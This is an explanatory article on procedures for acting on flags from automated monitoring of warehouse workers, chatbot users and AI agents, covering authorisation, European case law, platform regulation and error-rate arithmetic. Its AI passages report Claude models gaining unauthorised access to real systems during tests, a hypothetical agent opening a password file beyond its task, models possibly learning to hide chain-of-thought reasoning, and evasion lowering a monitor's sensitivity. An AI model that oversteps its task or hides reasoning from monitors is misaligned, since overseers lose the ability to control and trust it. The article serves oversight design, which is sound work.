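# Procedural requirements for acting on evidence from AI monitoring systems

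## Flags, findings and actions

Automated monitoring means using software to watch what people or machines do and flag conduct that may break a rule. Employers run it on warehouse scanners and office laptops. Online services run it on their customers' messages, and AI developers run it on AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. The software usually produces an alert or a score, and somebody then has to decide whether to discipline the worker, close the account or stop the agent. Procedural requirements cover who must approve the monitoring, how somebody checks an alert, how the accused person can respond and who can undo a mistake.

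Amazon's French logistics company, for example, gives each warehouse worker a scanner. It uses the record of every scan to calculate indicators of that worker's quality, productivity and inactivity, according to *Employee monitoring*, a case summary from the European Data Protection Board. If someone storing items scans nothing for more than ten minutes, the system registers "idle time", PPC Land reported in *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* (the GDPR is the EU's data protection law).

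In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Canada. OpenAI later told a Canadian minister in a letter that human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken its usage policies and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer the case, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. In February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police alleged that the account's holder, aged 18, had killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life.

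In a hypothetical case, a company assigns an AI agent to fix a failing test in one software project. The monitoring software reads the agent's commands and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers). It flags one command because the command would open a file of passwords belonging to another project. The agent may have been going beyond its task, or the test may have needed that file and the engineer who wrote the instructions forgot to mention it.

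### What a flag leaves open

A *monitor* is an automated system that watches conduct and marks some of it as suspect. In each setting, a monitor produced a *flag*, an unchecked signal that something may be wrong. The worker, the user and the agent are the *subjects* of these flags. A *finding* is a conclusion, reached by checking the flag, about what happened and which rule it broke. An *interim measure* is a temporary, reversible step taken before a finding, such as pausing the agent. A *sanction* is a lasting adverse action based on a finding, such as dismissal or a permanent ban. But an interim suspension that nobody reviews for six months has become a sanction without a finding.

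Treating a flag as a finding ignores whatever the monitor could not observe. Amazon's flag means that no scan took place for ten minutes. Calling the worker "idle" is an interpretation, since a broken scanner or a blocked aisle would produce the same record. GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, a 2025 report by the US Congress's audit office, gives the example of a hotel housekeeper who cannot finish a room because there are no towels. She could explain this to a supervisor on site, but under digital surveillance she may get a reprimand. GAO also heard that some tools miss reading, research and time spent helping colleagues, and that some employers believe the tools do not make mistakes. Its evidence on these points comes mainly from interviews with stakeholders at 11 organisations, so it is better evidence of how the error happens than of how often it happens.

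In the chatbot user's case, a flag on violent text does not show what the user meant. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people may talk about violence in ways that are fictional, historical, political, personal or potentially dangerous. The flag also does not determine what to do. OpenAI's reviewers had to answer one question about its policies and another about the police, and they answered them differently. A company that acted on the flag alone would be using a single alert to decide both. The agent's case depends on what the engineer had permitted, which may not appear anywhere in the log.

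Flags often turn out to be right. OPB's *A woman is ordered to repay $2,000 after her employer used software* (2023) describes a Canadian worker whose employer used time-tracking software and could not account for 50 of her hours. She argued that she had spent much of her time on paper documents, but the software also tracked printing, and the company found no sign that she had printed much. She had also admitted to her manager, on video, that she had logged time on files she never worked on. The tribunal dismissed her claims and ordered her to repay $2,000. The print record is weaker support than it looks because it came from the same software as the flag, but her admission did not come from the software and is hard to explain away.

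Employment Law Worldview's *Working from home or hardly working* describes an Australian case in which, by contrast, a person noticed something wrong before anyone consulted the software. A database manager kept turning up late to online meetings, so his manager checked his system activity and found that it was negligible for periods when he had claimed to be working. The Fair Work Commission held in 2026 that his dismissal was not unfair.

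### Procedural legitimacy

A decision has *procedural legitimacy* when an authorised body made it through a fair and reliable process. A correct decision can lack this legitimacy. If a manager sacks a thief on the toss of a coin, the thief has a good complaint even though the result is correct. Procedural legitimacy consists of authority, accuracy, fairness to the subject and accountability.

Authority means that whoever approved the monitoring and whoever took the action were entitled to do so. The Amazon litigation shows that this can depend on the age of the record. France's privacy regulator fined the company €32 million in December 2023, and two years later the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a digest from the association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, reports that the judges found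 the inactivity indicators went no further than Amazon's legitimate interests required, but faulted the company for keeping all its indicators, without distinction, for 31 days for various purposes. A manager who looked into an idle-time flag the same afternoon therefore had a fairly strong legal basis, while one who used a flag from four weeks earlier was relying on a record that Amazon had not justified keeping, even though the data were just as accurate.

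Accuracy depends on how often the monitor errs, which someone has to measure, and on whether the later check is good enough to catch the errors. Fairness to the subject means telling them what they are accused of and letting them give their answer to someone who has not already made up their mind. Accountability means that a named person gives reasons for the decision and keeps a record of it, and that someone else can overturn the decision.

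An *exclusionary rule* bars the use of evidence because of how somebody obtained it or because it is unreliable. American criminal courts, for instance, generally don't let prosecutors prove guilt with what the police seized in an unlawful search, even when it is plainly genuine. Employers and online services mostly face no such rule in their internal decisions, but they can still ask whether they may use a piece of evidence before they weigh it. If they never ask, the requirement to get permission for monitoring becomes a formality, because a manager who monitors staff without permission can still use whatever they find.

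Auditors assume that an organisation's own records may be wrong. International auditing standards require evidence that is *sufficient*, meaning there is enough of it, and *appropriate*, meaning it is relevant and reliable. Auditors generally trust evidence from outside the organisation more than evidence the organisation produces. They must also document their work so that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job could follow it. By the same approach, someone investigating a flag would look for *corroboration*, which is support from evidence that does not depend on the monitor, and keep records that would let someone new to the case reopen it.

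For AI agents there is also AI control, a field of research on how to stay safe even if nobody can trust the model.

### Error and respect

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) sets out the main reasons for following procedural requirements when AI assists judges. Most of the reasoning also applies to AI monitors, even when an organisation is fairly sure that a flag is right.

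On one view procedure matters only because it reduces error. The American legal scholar Richard Posner argued that legal procedures should minimise the sum of two costs, the cost of wrong decisions and the direct cost of the procedure itself. An extra step is then worth having when

$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the step prevents a wrong decision, $L$ is the loss that the wrong decision would cause and $c$ is what the step costs. Suppose a manager's review of a flag costs €10 and a wrongful dismissal does €20,000 of damage. The review breaks even if it prevents one such dismissal in every 2,000 flags. If the only consequence is a warning email that does €5 of damage when it is wrong, no review at that price can ever pay. Posner's losses include the guilty who escape as well as the innocent who suffer, so the same arithmetic can justify a second look at a flag that a reviewer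 was about to dismiss.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin also tied procedure to correct outcomes, but he argued that a wrong judgment does a moral harm that savings elsewhere cannot offset. He still did not think that anyone has a right to the most accurate procedure possible, because a society has other things to pay for.

Others hold that procedure also respects the person. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that someone facing a legal decision is a responsible agent whom the court should inform and consult, not an object to dispose of. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, two American law professors, write that a right to contest a decision "affords a form of respect to individual people in the system". This view differs from Posner's when everybody, including the worker, knows the worker is guilty. A hearing is a waste by Posner's calculation because it cannot change the finding,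 but on the respect view the employer still owes the worker one.

The two camps also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Opaque AI systems often come with explanations that are plausible but don't reflect how the system reached its output. Metikoš and van Domselaar show that someone who cares mainly about respect can accept such explanations, since human judges do not disclose their real motives either, and a litigant can still argue with the reasons given. Someone who wants to find errors can't accept them, because the subject may waste the hearing disputing a factor that barely counted. For monitoring systems the second view seems stronger, because a worker who has ten minutes with a manager to contest a flag needs to know what actually triggered it.

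The two views usually lead to the same recommendation, though, because the subject often knows what the monitor missed, as the housekeeper did about the towels. They differ again over AI agents. The error view gives an engineer a reason to ask the agent why it ran the command, and to test the answer like any other evidence. The respect view gives no such reason unless AI systems are owed respect, which is an open question. Even so, a customer whose work depends on the agent may well have a claim to be heard.

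A more practical argument for fair procedure rests on what people do when a decision goes against them. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the American psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and the courts, then interviewed about half of them again a year later. Whether people felt they had been treated fairly affected how legitimate they thought the authorities were, over and above whether they had won or lost. Metikoš and van Domselaar report that Tyler and a fellow psychologist, Allan Lind, explained this by arguing that people infer how much a group values them from how its authorities treat them. The qualities that matter are impartiality, trustworthiness, respect and a chance to speak. If this carries over to workplaces and online services, an employer who hears a worker out before dismissal should meet less resentment even when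 the outcome is the same. But Tyler measured perceptions, and a procedure that leaves people feeling well treated can still get the facts wrong.

### The objection that procedure makes bad monitoring respectable

In *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute draws on Tyler's findings to warn that if people judge justice largely by procedure, a company can win acceptance with a fair-looking process without changing its policies. Her example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews individual decisions but not the policies behind them. She grants that safeguards help make automated decisions more accurate, consistent and fair. She uses "procedural fetishism" to mean the further assumption that transparency and due process can tame power, and she thinks this assumption distracts from whether a practice should exist at all.

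Zalnieriute had already made the argument about state surveillance in Verfassungsblog's *Procedural Fetishism and Mass Surveillance under the ECHR* (2021). The European Court of Human Rights had just ruled that parts of Britain's surveillance regime violated the rights to privacy and free expression, and campaigners welcomed the ruling. She read it as endorsing bulk surveillance as long as the procedures are in order. In a warehouse, the equivalent would be spending years negotiating how workers can appeal against idle-time flags without asking whether workers should be timed.

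Kaminski and Urban answer that procedural rights are valuable even though they don't solve every problem. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that these rights make something bad look respectable. A better reply is to require approval before monitoring begins and give whoever approves it a real power to refuse. The French regulator and the Council of State disagreed about Amazon's idle-time indicator, but both considered whether the company could use it at all, separately from how it handled any one flag. Later steps can also inform that decision. If most appeals against a monitor's flags succeed, the record of those appeals is about the best evidence for switching it off.

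The reply fails where a company approves its own monitoring and nobody outside the company can refuse permission, so Zalnieriute's objection mostly holds there. The objection is weaker when the monitoring is of AI agents, because she is concerned with power over people, although an agent's logs may contain a lot of what its users wrote.

### The steps in order

1. Before the monitoring starts, a body with the power to refuse approves its purpose, its scope and the rules it will enforce.
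2. The operator measures how often the monitor is wrong.
3. When a flag arrives, a reviewer looks for corroboration and for innocent explanations. If waiting would be dangerous, someone with authority takes an interim measure and sets a date for it to end.
4. Someone decides whether the organisation may use the evidence at all.
5. A person who is the subject of the flag learns of the accusation and replies.
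6. A decision-maker makes a finding, or declines to, and chooses an action that the proof and their own authority can support.
7. Somebody else hears any appeal, and the organisation corrects the record, the harm and, if need be, the monitor.

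## Authorising the monitoring before it starts

An authorisation is a written decision made before monitoring starts by someone with the power to refuse it. It states who ordered the monitoring and why, what the monitor collects, who may see the results, how long the organisation keeps them, what it tells the subjects, and which actions a flag may lead to. A limit on how far back to search, such as 30 days, is much easier to agree on before anyone knows who will benefit from it. Once there is a flag, the manager setting that limit knows whose records they are and may already want a particular answer.

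### The Bărbulescu factors

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The company's rules banned personal use of its computers but did not mention monitoring. On 3 July 2007 the company circulated a notice warning staff that it would monitor and punish misconduct, and from 5 to 13 July it recorded his messages in real time. He signed the notice between 3 and 13 July, so he may have read it only after the recording began.

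On 13 July the company showed him charts of his internet use and asked him to explain them. He replied that he had used the account only for work. Fifty minutes after its first request, the company confronted him with a 45-page transcript of his messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. It dismissed him on 1 August, and two Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

By 11 votes to 6, the judges in the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) held that the Romanian courts had not adequately protected his private life and correspondence. They set out six factors for national courts to consider:

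1. Notice. The employer should normally tell employees about the monitoring clearly and before it begins. The Romanian appeal court had relied on a warning not to use company resources for personal purposes, which is different from a warning that someone may read your messages.
2. Extent. Recording when and how much someone writes intrudes less than reading what they wrote. It also matters how long the monitoring lasts, whether it covers everything and how many people see the results.
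3. Reasons. Reading content needs a weightier justification. One Romanian court had mentioned damage to IT systems, legal liability and lost trade secrets, but the judges called these examples theoretical, since nobody suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to any of them.
4. Less intrusive means. Could the employer have achieved its aim without opening the full messages? It already had charts showing that he used the internet more than his colleagues, which might have been enough for a warning.
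5. Consequences. Courts should look at how hard the results hit the employee, and at whether the employer used them for the aim it had declared. Bărbulescu received the most severe sanction available.
6. Safeguards. In particular, the employer should not be able to read messages unless it has told the employee in advance that it might.

The employee must also be able to take the matter to a court afterwards.

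These are factors to weigh, so an employer who gave poor notice but had an excellent reason for monitoring might still win. The European Court of Human Rights' question-and-answer sheet, *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), explains that employers may still monitor messages and dismiss people for personal internet use, as long as there are adequate safeguards against abuse. Bărbulescu won his case but received only €1,365 in costs and no damages. Still, anyone drafting an authorisation would be wise to address each factor in writing.

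The company's best argument was that he had denied any personal use and it could test his denial only by reading the messages. That would be a decent argument for an employer that started reading after the denial, but this company had been recording the contents for over a week before it asked him anything. The judges noted that no Romanian court had established when the company opened the messages, and they thought that allowing access at any stage of a disciplinary case conflicted with transparency. An authorisation should therefore state when a reviewer may go from charts to content, and who has to agree. The French government, which intervened in the case, described one such arrangement. French courts presume that data on work equipment are professional unless the employee has clearly marked them as personal. If the data are marked as personal, the employer can ask a court to send a bailiff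 to open them.

### What platforms may not process and must disclose

A company that relies on the Bărbulescu factors can't be sure how a court will weigh them. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), replaces some of this weighing with flat bans for companies that organise paid work through an app or website, such as food delivery and ride-hailing firms. Its data rules protect self-employed people as well as employees, and the bans apply from the start of recruitment.

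Under Article 7, platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or about private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives. They may not collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. They may not predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as collective bargaining, or infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, migration status, religion, disability, health, union membership or sexual orientation. They may not identify a worker by searching a biometric database for a match. If Bărbulescu had worked for a platform, it could not lawfully have run his messages to his fiancée through an automated monitor, even if it had given him notice.

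Article 8 comes closest to requiring an authorisation. It classes all such monitoring as high-risk under the GDPR, so the platform must carry out a data-protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people concerned. The platform must seek the views of workers and their representatives, and give the representatives the finished assessment. But it does not need their agreement, so the platform still approves its own monitoring.

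Article 9 deals with disclosure. The platform must say in writing, in plain language, that it uses a monitoring system or is about to introduce one, which kinds of data and activity the system covers, what it is for, how it works and who receives the data. For a system that takes or supports decisions, the platform must also disclose the main parameters, their relative importance and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. Workers get a concise version by their first working day, again before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. Their representatives get a detailed version before the platform starts using the system. (Articles 10 and 11 cover human oversight and review of the decisions that follow.)

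Article 9 does not require platforms to tell people how long they keep monitoring data, but the GDPR does. This requirement is easy to forget, and it was the one on which Amazon lost in France.

### Which of these rules apply yet

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted only three countries, leaving out Lithuania. In Germany, the upper house of parliament was still asking the government for a draft bill that autumn (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*).

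A worker generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. So a courier in most of the EU cannot yet rely on Article 7 in a dispute with a platform and has to use the GDPR and existing labour law instead.

German works councils, which employees elect to represent them, already have co-determination rights over equipment that monitors staff. These are much stronger than a right to give views. But in January 2026 the Federal Labour Court held that a delivery area run purely through an app is not an establishment that can have its own works council (Parekh and Bell, *EU Platform Work Directive*). The workers whom an app monitors most closely may therefore have no body that could refuse the monitoring, a problem that a new statute will need to solve.

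The EU's AI Act treats AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk, and it will require employers in every kind of workplace to tell workers and their representatives before using one. The Act's duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's ban on AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

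California has also begun by restricting emotion monitoring. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883, which restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems, and AB 1331, which generally prohibits surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). He also signed SB 947, which deals with human checks before automated discipline. New Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, but SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027.

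Most Californian employers can still approve their own monitoring under AB 1883. The bill does not ban workplace surveillance tools in general and permits their use for safety, the trade publication HR Dive reported. An idle-time indicator like Amazon's would probably still be allowed. Legislators removed workers' right to sue from the bill before passing it, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, so a worker who suspects a breach must rely on the state to seek a penalty.

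### What terms of service can authorise

An online service can reasonably use its terms of service, the contract with its users, to set out its rules, disclose that software scans messages and that staff may read the ones it flags, and list what may follow, such as closing an account or contacting the police. Users who have read such terms have been given notice. For services that host users' content, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the terms to describe moderation tools, including automated decisions and human review.

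Terms of service mainly provide notice, though, and can't make unlawful monitoring lawful. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and freely given, and a company can't obtain it by burying a sentence in a long document that users have to accept. A company may process data that it needs to perform a contract, but in a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice limited this to processing that is objectively indispensable to the service. Companies that scan for abuse therefore often rely on their "legitimate interests" instead, which requires them to weigh those interests against the user's, whatever the terms say.

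Terms also don't bind people who never accepted them. Someone who pastes a friend's messages into a chatbot to ask for advice exposes those messages to monitoring, even though the friend never agreed to it.

A clause in the terms of service that lets a company use data "to protect and improve our services" doesn't specify a purpose, because almost any use would fit it. A separate internal authorisation has to set out the important decisions, such as who may read a flagged conversation and what would justify calling the police. The company will usually be approving its own monitoring. Requiring approval from an executive outside the safety team, with real power to refuse, would be better than nothing, but letting a regulator or outside auditor read the authorisation would be better still.

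### Why monitoring an AI agent needs a mandate

The transcript of an AI agent's work contains whatever the agent read and whatever people told it, so monitoring the agent can affect people's privacy, even though few people think the agent itself has a right to privacy. The agent from the earlier example, which opened another project's password file, would leave a transcript containing an engineer's instructions and perhaps the passwords. If it had opened a customer database, the transcript could contain customers' names and addresses.

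Monitoring AI agents also monitors the staff who use them. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its agents. Records from such monitoring can show what each engineer asked for, when, and how often the result failed. The announcement also describes a cut in the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold customer data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Automated accounts belong in that count because automated monitors also read the data they can access.

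A mandate is also needed so that people can act quickly. Someone who sees an agent doing damage at night needs to know whether they may stop it. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests run by an outside organisation. It then built a monitor that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the monitor flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic had decided in advance that software could halt a run, which is sensible where waiting for a person would take too long. Someone also needs to be responsible for deciding when to restart, which is a slower decision. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and kept some of them paused until someone could review them by hand.

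A mandate also has to define the agent's task, because the monitor needs something to compare the agent's conduct with. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to give the monitor the same information. It wants them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. Such an instruction still applies if the connection is left open by mistake. In the July incidents, the models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to doubt whether the systems it saw were real.

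Monitoring can also miss some of the places where agents run. Anthropic had been monitoring its internal coding agents since at least April, but it admits that its work on containment and monitoring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A mandate should list the places where agents run, including contractors' systems, so that gaps are easier to spot.

### When security logs become performance evidence

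Under the GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation*, an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Reusing data for a new purpose is probably the most common way for a well-authorised system to go wrong, because the data already exist, nobody has to buy software or ask for a budget, and each request looks small.

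Suppose a company with 400 employees logs when and from where each account connects to its network. The approved purpose is to catch intruders using stolen accounts. Four security analysts can read the logs, which the company deletes after 60 days. A sales manager suspects that one of his staff starts late, and asks security for her login times. On 22 of the last 40 working days, she first connected after 10:00, although her contracted start time is 9:00.

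The logged times are accurate, but they are more useful to the security team looking for intruders than to the manager checking when employees start work. An intruder using a stolen account has to connect, so the log will contain every such intrusion. But an employee can spend the first hour phoning clients or reading on paper, without connecting. Any testing the company did would have measured how well the system catches intruders, not late starters.

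The manager also asked about only one employee, so he cannot know whether her colleagues connect after 10:00 just as often. If 150 of them do, he can conclude very little from the figure of 22 days. Bărbulescu's employer at least compared him with his colleagues. The employee's company had also told staff that the logs were there to protect their accounts. Without notice of any other use, she had no reason to keep a record of her morning calls, so she now lacks the evidence she would need to defend herself.

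The GDPR lists five considerations for deciding whether a new use of data is compatible with the original one. The link between catching intruders and timing employees is weak. The context is employment, where people can't easily object. Login times are much less sensitive than health records, which helps the company. The possible consequences include dismissal, and the company has added no safeguards for the new use. The reuse looks incompatible, though a company that had warned staff and compared the whole team would have a better case.

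The manager can still talk to her, or look at missed deadlines and client complaints. He can also ask for a new authorisation covering attendance, which would apply only to records made after staff have had notice. Whether he may use the 22 late logins he has already seen is a separate decision about evidence.

For a few weeks, this protects people who really are starting late and wastes accurate information that the company has already paid for. But employees who learn that the security system also records when they start work have a reason to avoid it, for example by leaving a laptop connected overnight, which makes the system worse at catching intruders.

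Reuse can spoil the monitoring of AI models in much the same way, even where nobody's privacy is involved. A monitor may read a model's chain of thought for signs of misconduct. If developers also reward or penalise the model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide its reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this kind of training for that reason, but found that it had accidentally trained models this way in a fraction of its runs.

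Using evidence for a purpose other than the one the monitoring was authorised for is sometimes justified. A security analyst checking a stolen account might find a credible plan to hurt someone, and the rules should not require her to ignore it. The authorisation should list such exceptions and name the person who decides whether one applies.

### A model authorisation

This example is for the same company, on the assumption that its staff also use AI agents.

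| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Who orders it | The head of security. |
| Who approves it | One director from outside security and two elected staff representatives. Any of them can refuse. The data protection officer advises. |
| Purpose | To detect stolen accounts, and access to files beyond what a person's job or an agent's task allows. |
| Data collected | Login times, locations and devices; names of files opened; agents' commands and chains of thought. The monitor does not collect private messages, keystrokes or camera images, and does not infer emotions. |
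| Opening content | After a flag, a reviewer may open a file or a full transcript if a company lawyer agrees in writing. |
| Who may see the data | Four named security analysts. Line managers have no access. |
| Retention | 60 days. Records in an open case stay until the case and any appeal end. |
| Notice | Everyone whose account the monitor covers, including contractors, receives this page before monitoring starts or on their first day. Each agent's prompt states its limits as instructions, and the monitor receives the same limits. |
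| Action on a flag alone | An analyst may lock an account for up to 24 hours. The monitor may block an agent's action and end its run. |
| Halting and restarting agents | Any analyst may halt a run. The head of security decides whether it restarts. |
| Sanctions | None without a finding. |
| Other uses | None, including attendance, performance reviews and the training of AI models. If an analyst finds evidence of a serious crime or a danger to life, the company's chief lawyer decides who receives it and records why. |
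| Expiry | 12 months. Before renewing, the approvers see the number of flags, the number that proved wrong and every request to use the data for something else. |

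## Measuring how often the monitor is wrong

The approvers in the model authorisation learn how many flags proved wrong when it comes up for renewal after 12 months. They also need an estimate before monitoring starts, because they can't sensibly decide what a flag should lead to without knowing roughly how often flags are wrong. The software vendor may offer a single figure, such as "99% accurate", but this is nearly useless on its own.

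### From error rates to the chance that a flag is right

Four quantities matter:

- The *base rate* is the share of all monitored cases in which misconduct really occurs.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of real misconduct that the monitor flags.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that the monitor flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct.

The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor flags, which is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. A rate of 0.5% means the monitor flags one in every 200 innocent cases. The share of flags that are wrong could still be anywhere from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, depending on how many innocent cases there are for each guilty one.

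To get precision from the other three, suppose there are $N$ cases, with base rate $b$, sensitivity $s$ and false positive rate $f$. Misconduct occurs in $bN$ cases, and the monitor flags $sbN$ of them. The other $(1-b)N$ cases are innocent, and the monitor flags $f(1-b)N$ of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and $N$ cancels out:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)}$$

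This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence.

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 AI agent sessions in a year, and in 100 of them the agent does something seriously outside its task. The monitor has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, which would be respectable.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
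| Innocent sessions | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |
| All sessions | about 5,095 | about 994,905 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,095 flags are correct, so precision is 1.9%, and a manager who treated every flag as proof would be wrong about 98% of the time. The monitor is still useful because a reviewer would have to read about 54 flagged sessions to find a bad one, compared with about 10,000 sessions chosen at random.

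Other measures can make the same monitor look much better. It classifies 99.5% of all sessions correctly, though a monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% correctly. If the developer tests it on a set in which half the sessions are bad, 99.5% of its flags will be right. That figure is far too high for the company, where one session in 10,000 is bad. For even half of the flags there to be right, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about one innocent session in 10,500.

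How strongly a flag indicates misconduct also depends on how likely misconduct was before the flag. A flag multiplies the odds of misconduct by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which here is 0.95 / 0.005 = 190. In a sweep of all sessions, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and a flag raises them to about 1 to 53, or a chance of about 2%. If engineers already had other reasons to think there was a 20% chance that a particular agent had misbehaved, the odds start at 1 to 4, and the same flag raises the chance to about 98%. This assumes that the engineers' reasons are independent of the flag. If they became suspicious because of a log entry that also triggered the monitor, they would be counting the same evidence twice.

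### Adding a second check

One way to improve low precision is to put every flagged session through a second check. Suppose this check has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, both worse than the monitor's. Of the 95 bad sessions that the monitor flagged, the check confirms about 86. Of the roughly 5,000 innocent ones, it wrongly confirms 100. The company now has about 186 sessions to investigate, and 46% of them are bad, but the check has dropped about 9 bad sessions that the monitor had caught.

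This calculation assumes that the check's errors are independent of the monitor's, meaning that the check is no more likely to flag an innocent session if the monitor has flagged it. This assumption is often false. Suppose both are language models that read the same transcript, and both flag any agent that opens a password file. They will both wrongly flag an agent whose task legitimately requires the file.

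Precision falls quickly as the overlap grows:

| Share of the monitor's false flags that the check repeats | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 100 | 46% |
| 10% | 500 | 15% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 3.3% |
| 100% | 5,000 | 1.7% |

If the second check repeats all of the monitor's false flags, precision is slightly lower than with no second check, because the check removes none of the false flags and loses a few of the correct ones. The developer's 2% false positive rate doesn't rule this out. Across all 999,900 innocent sessions, that rate would produce about 20,000 wrong results, which could easily include all 5,000 of the monitor's false flags.

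The company can easily measure the overlap by running the check on a few hundred flags that investigators have shown to be wrong and counting how many it also flags. If the overlap is large, a better version of the same check probably won't help much, and the company needs a check that uses different evidence. For the password file, that might mean asking the engineer what the task required, or checking whether the passwords ever left the machine. Human reviewers can also make the same errors as the monitor, particularly if they read its explanation before looking at the session.

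### Designing a validation

All these calculations need error rates, which come from a *validation*, a test of how well the monitor works in the conditions where the organisation will use it.

The innocent cases should come from real use, because made-up ones tend to lack the half-finished tasks, odd instructions and broken tools that cause false flags. The sample also has to be large. If a monitor flags none of $n$ innocent cases, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, because at that rate it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none by luck. A monitor that flags none of 1,000 innocent sessions could therefore still have a false positive rate of about 0.3%, or about 3,000 wrong flags a year at the company.

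Sensitivity is harder to measure because there are so few bad cases to test on. A random sample of 10,000 sessions would contain about one. Testers have to add bad cases by staging them or going back to known incidents, as Anthropic has done with its own monitors. But testers can only stage misconduct that somebody has thought of, and the known incidents leave out whatever went undetected, so the measured sensitivity is probably too high. Testers should state in the validation report where the bad cases came from.

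Someone then has to label each session as misconduct or innocent without seeing the monitor's score. A labeller who knows that the monitor flagged a session will look for something wrong with it and resolve doubtful points in the monitor's favour, which makes the monitor seem more accurate than it is. Mixing in unflagged sessions and removing the scores prevents most of this bias.

Labellers also make ordinary mistakes, and these matter more when misconduct is rare. If they wrongly label 1% of innocent sessions as bad, a random sample of 10,000 will produce about 100 false cases alongside the one real case. So a second person should check every "bad" label against a written definition of misconduct, and the report should include how often the two disagreed.

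#### Groups

A monitor's overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for some groups of people. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven programs that claimed to detect AI-written text. On average, the programs wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers, but very few essays by American schoolchildren. A university that knew only the overall error rate would not have known that non-native speakers were more likely to be wrongly accused.

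Equal error rates and equal precision across groups both sound fair, but they can conflict. Suppose the monitor from the session example has the same sensitivity and false positive rate for two departments, but misconduct occurs in 1% of cases in one and 0.1% in the other. Precision will be 66% in the department with more misconduct and 16% in the other. Flags are therefore much less trustworthy in the department with less misconduct, and making precision equal would require unequal error rates. The organisation should report both error rates and precision for each group, because the false positive rate measures an innocent person's risk of being flagged, while a reviewer assessing a flag needs to know the precision.

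For AI agents, it is useful to measure the monitor's error rates separately by kind of task, programming language and team. An agent doing security work routinely opens password files for legitimate reasons, so a monitor with a low overall false positive rate may still flag that agent constantly.

#### Evasion and later changes

A subject who knows about the monitor may try to evade it. The validation should include people who understand how the monitor works and try to commit the misconduct without being flagged, and it should report sensitivity for these cases separately. Ordinary statistics, such as the daily count of flags, would hardly reveal evasion. If evasion cut sensitivity from 95% to 60% in the session example, the monitor would miss 40 bad sessions instead of 5, but flags would fall only from about 5,095 to 5,060, and precision from 1.9% to 1.2%.

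The organisation should repeat the validation whenever the monitor, the rules or the work changes, including when someone adjusts the score at which the monitor raises a flag. AI agents can also change more suddenly than a workforce usually does, because a company may replace the model behind an agent several times a year. A monitor tested on the old model's chains of thought may perform badly on the new model's. Each flag should include the version numbers of the monitor and the model, so that a reviewer can look up the error rates that apply.

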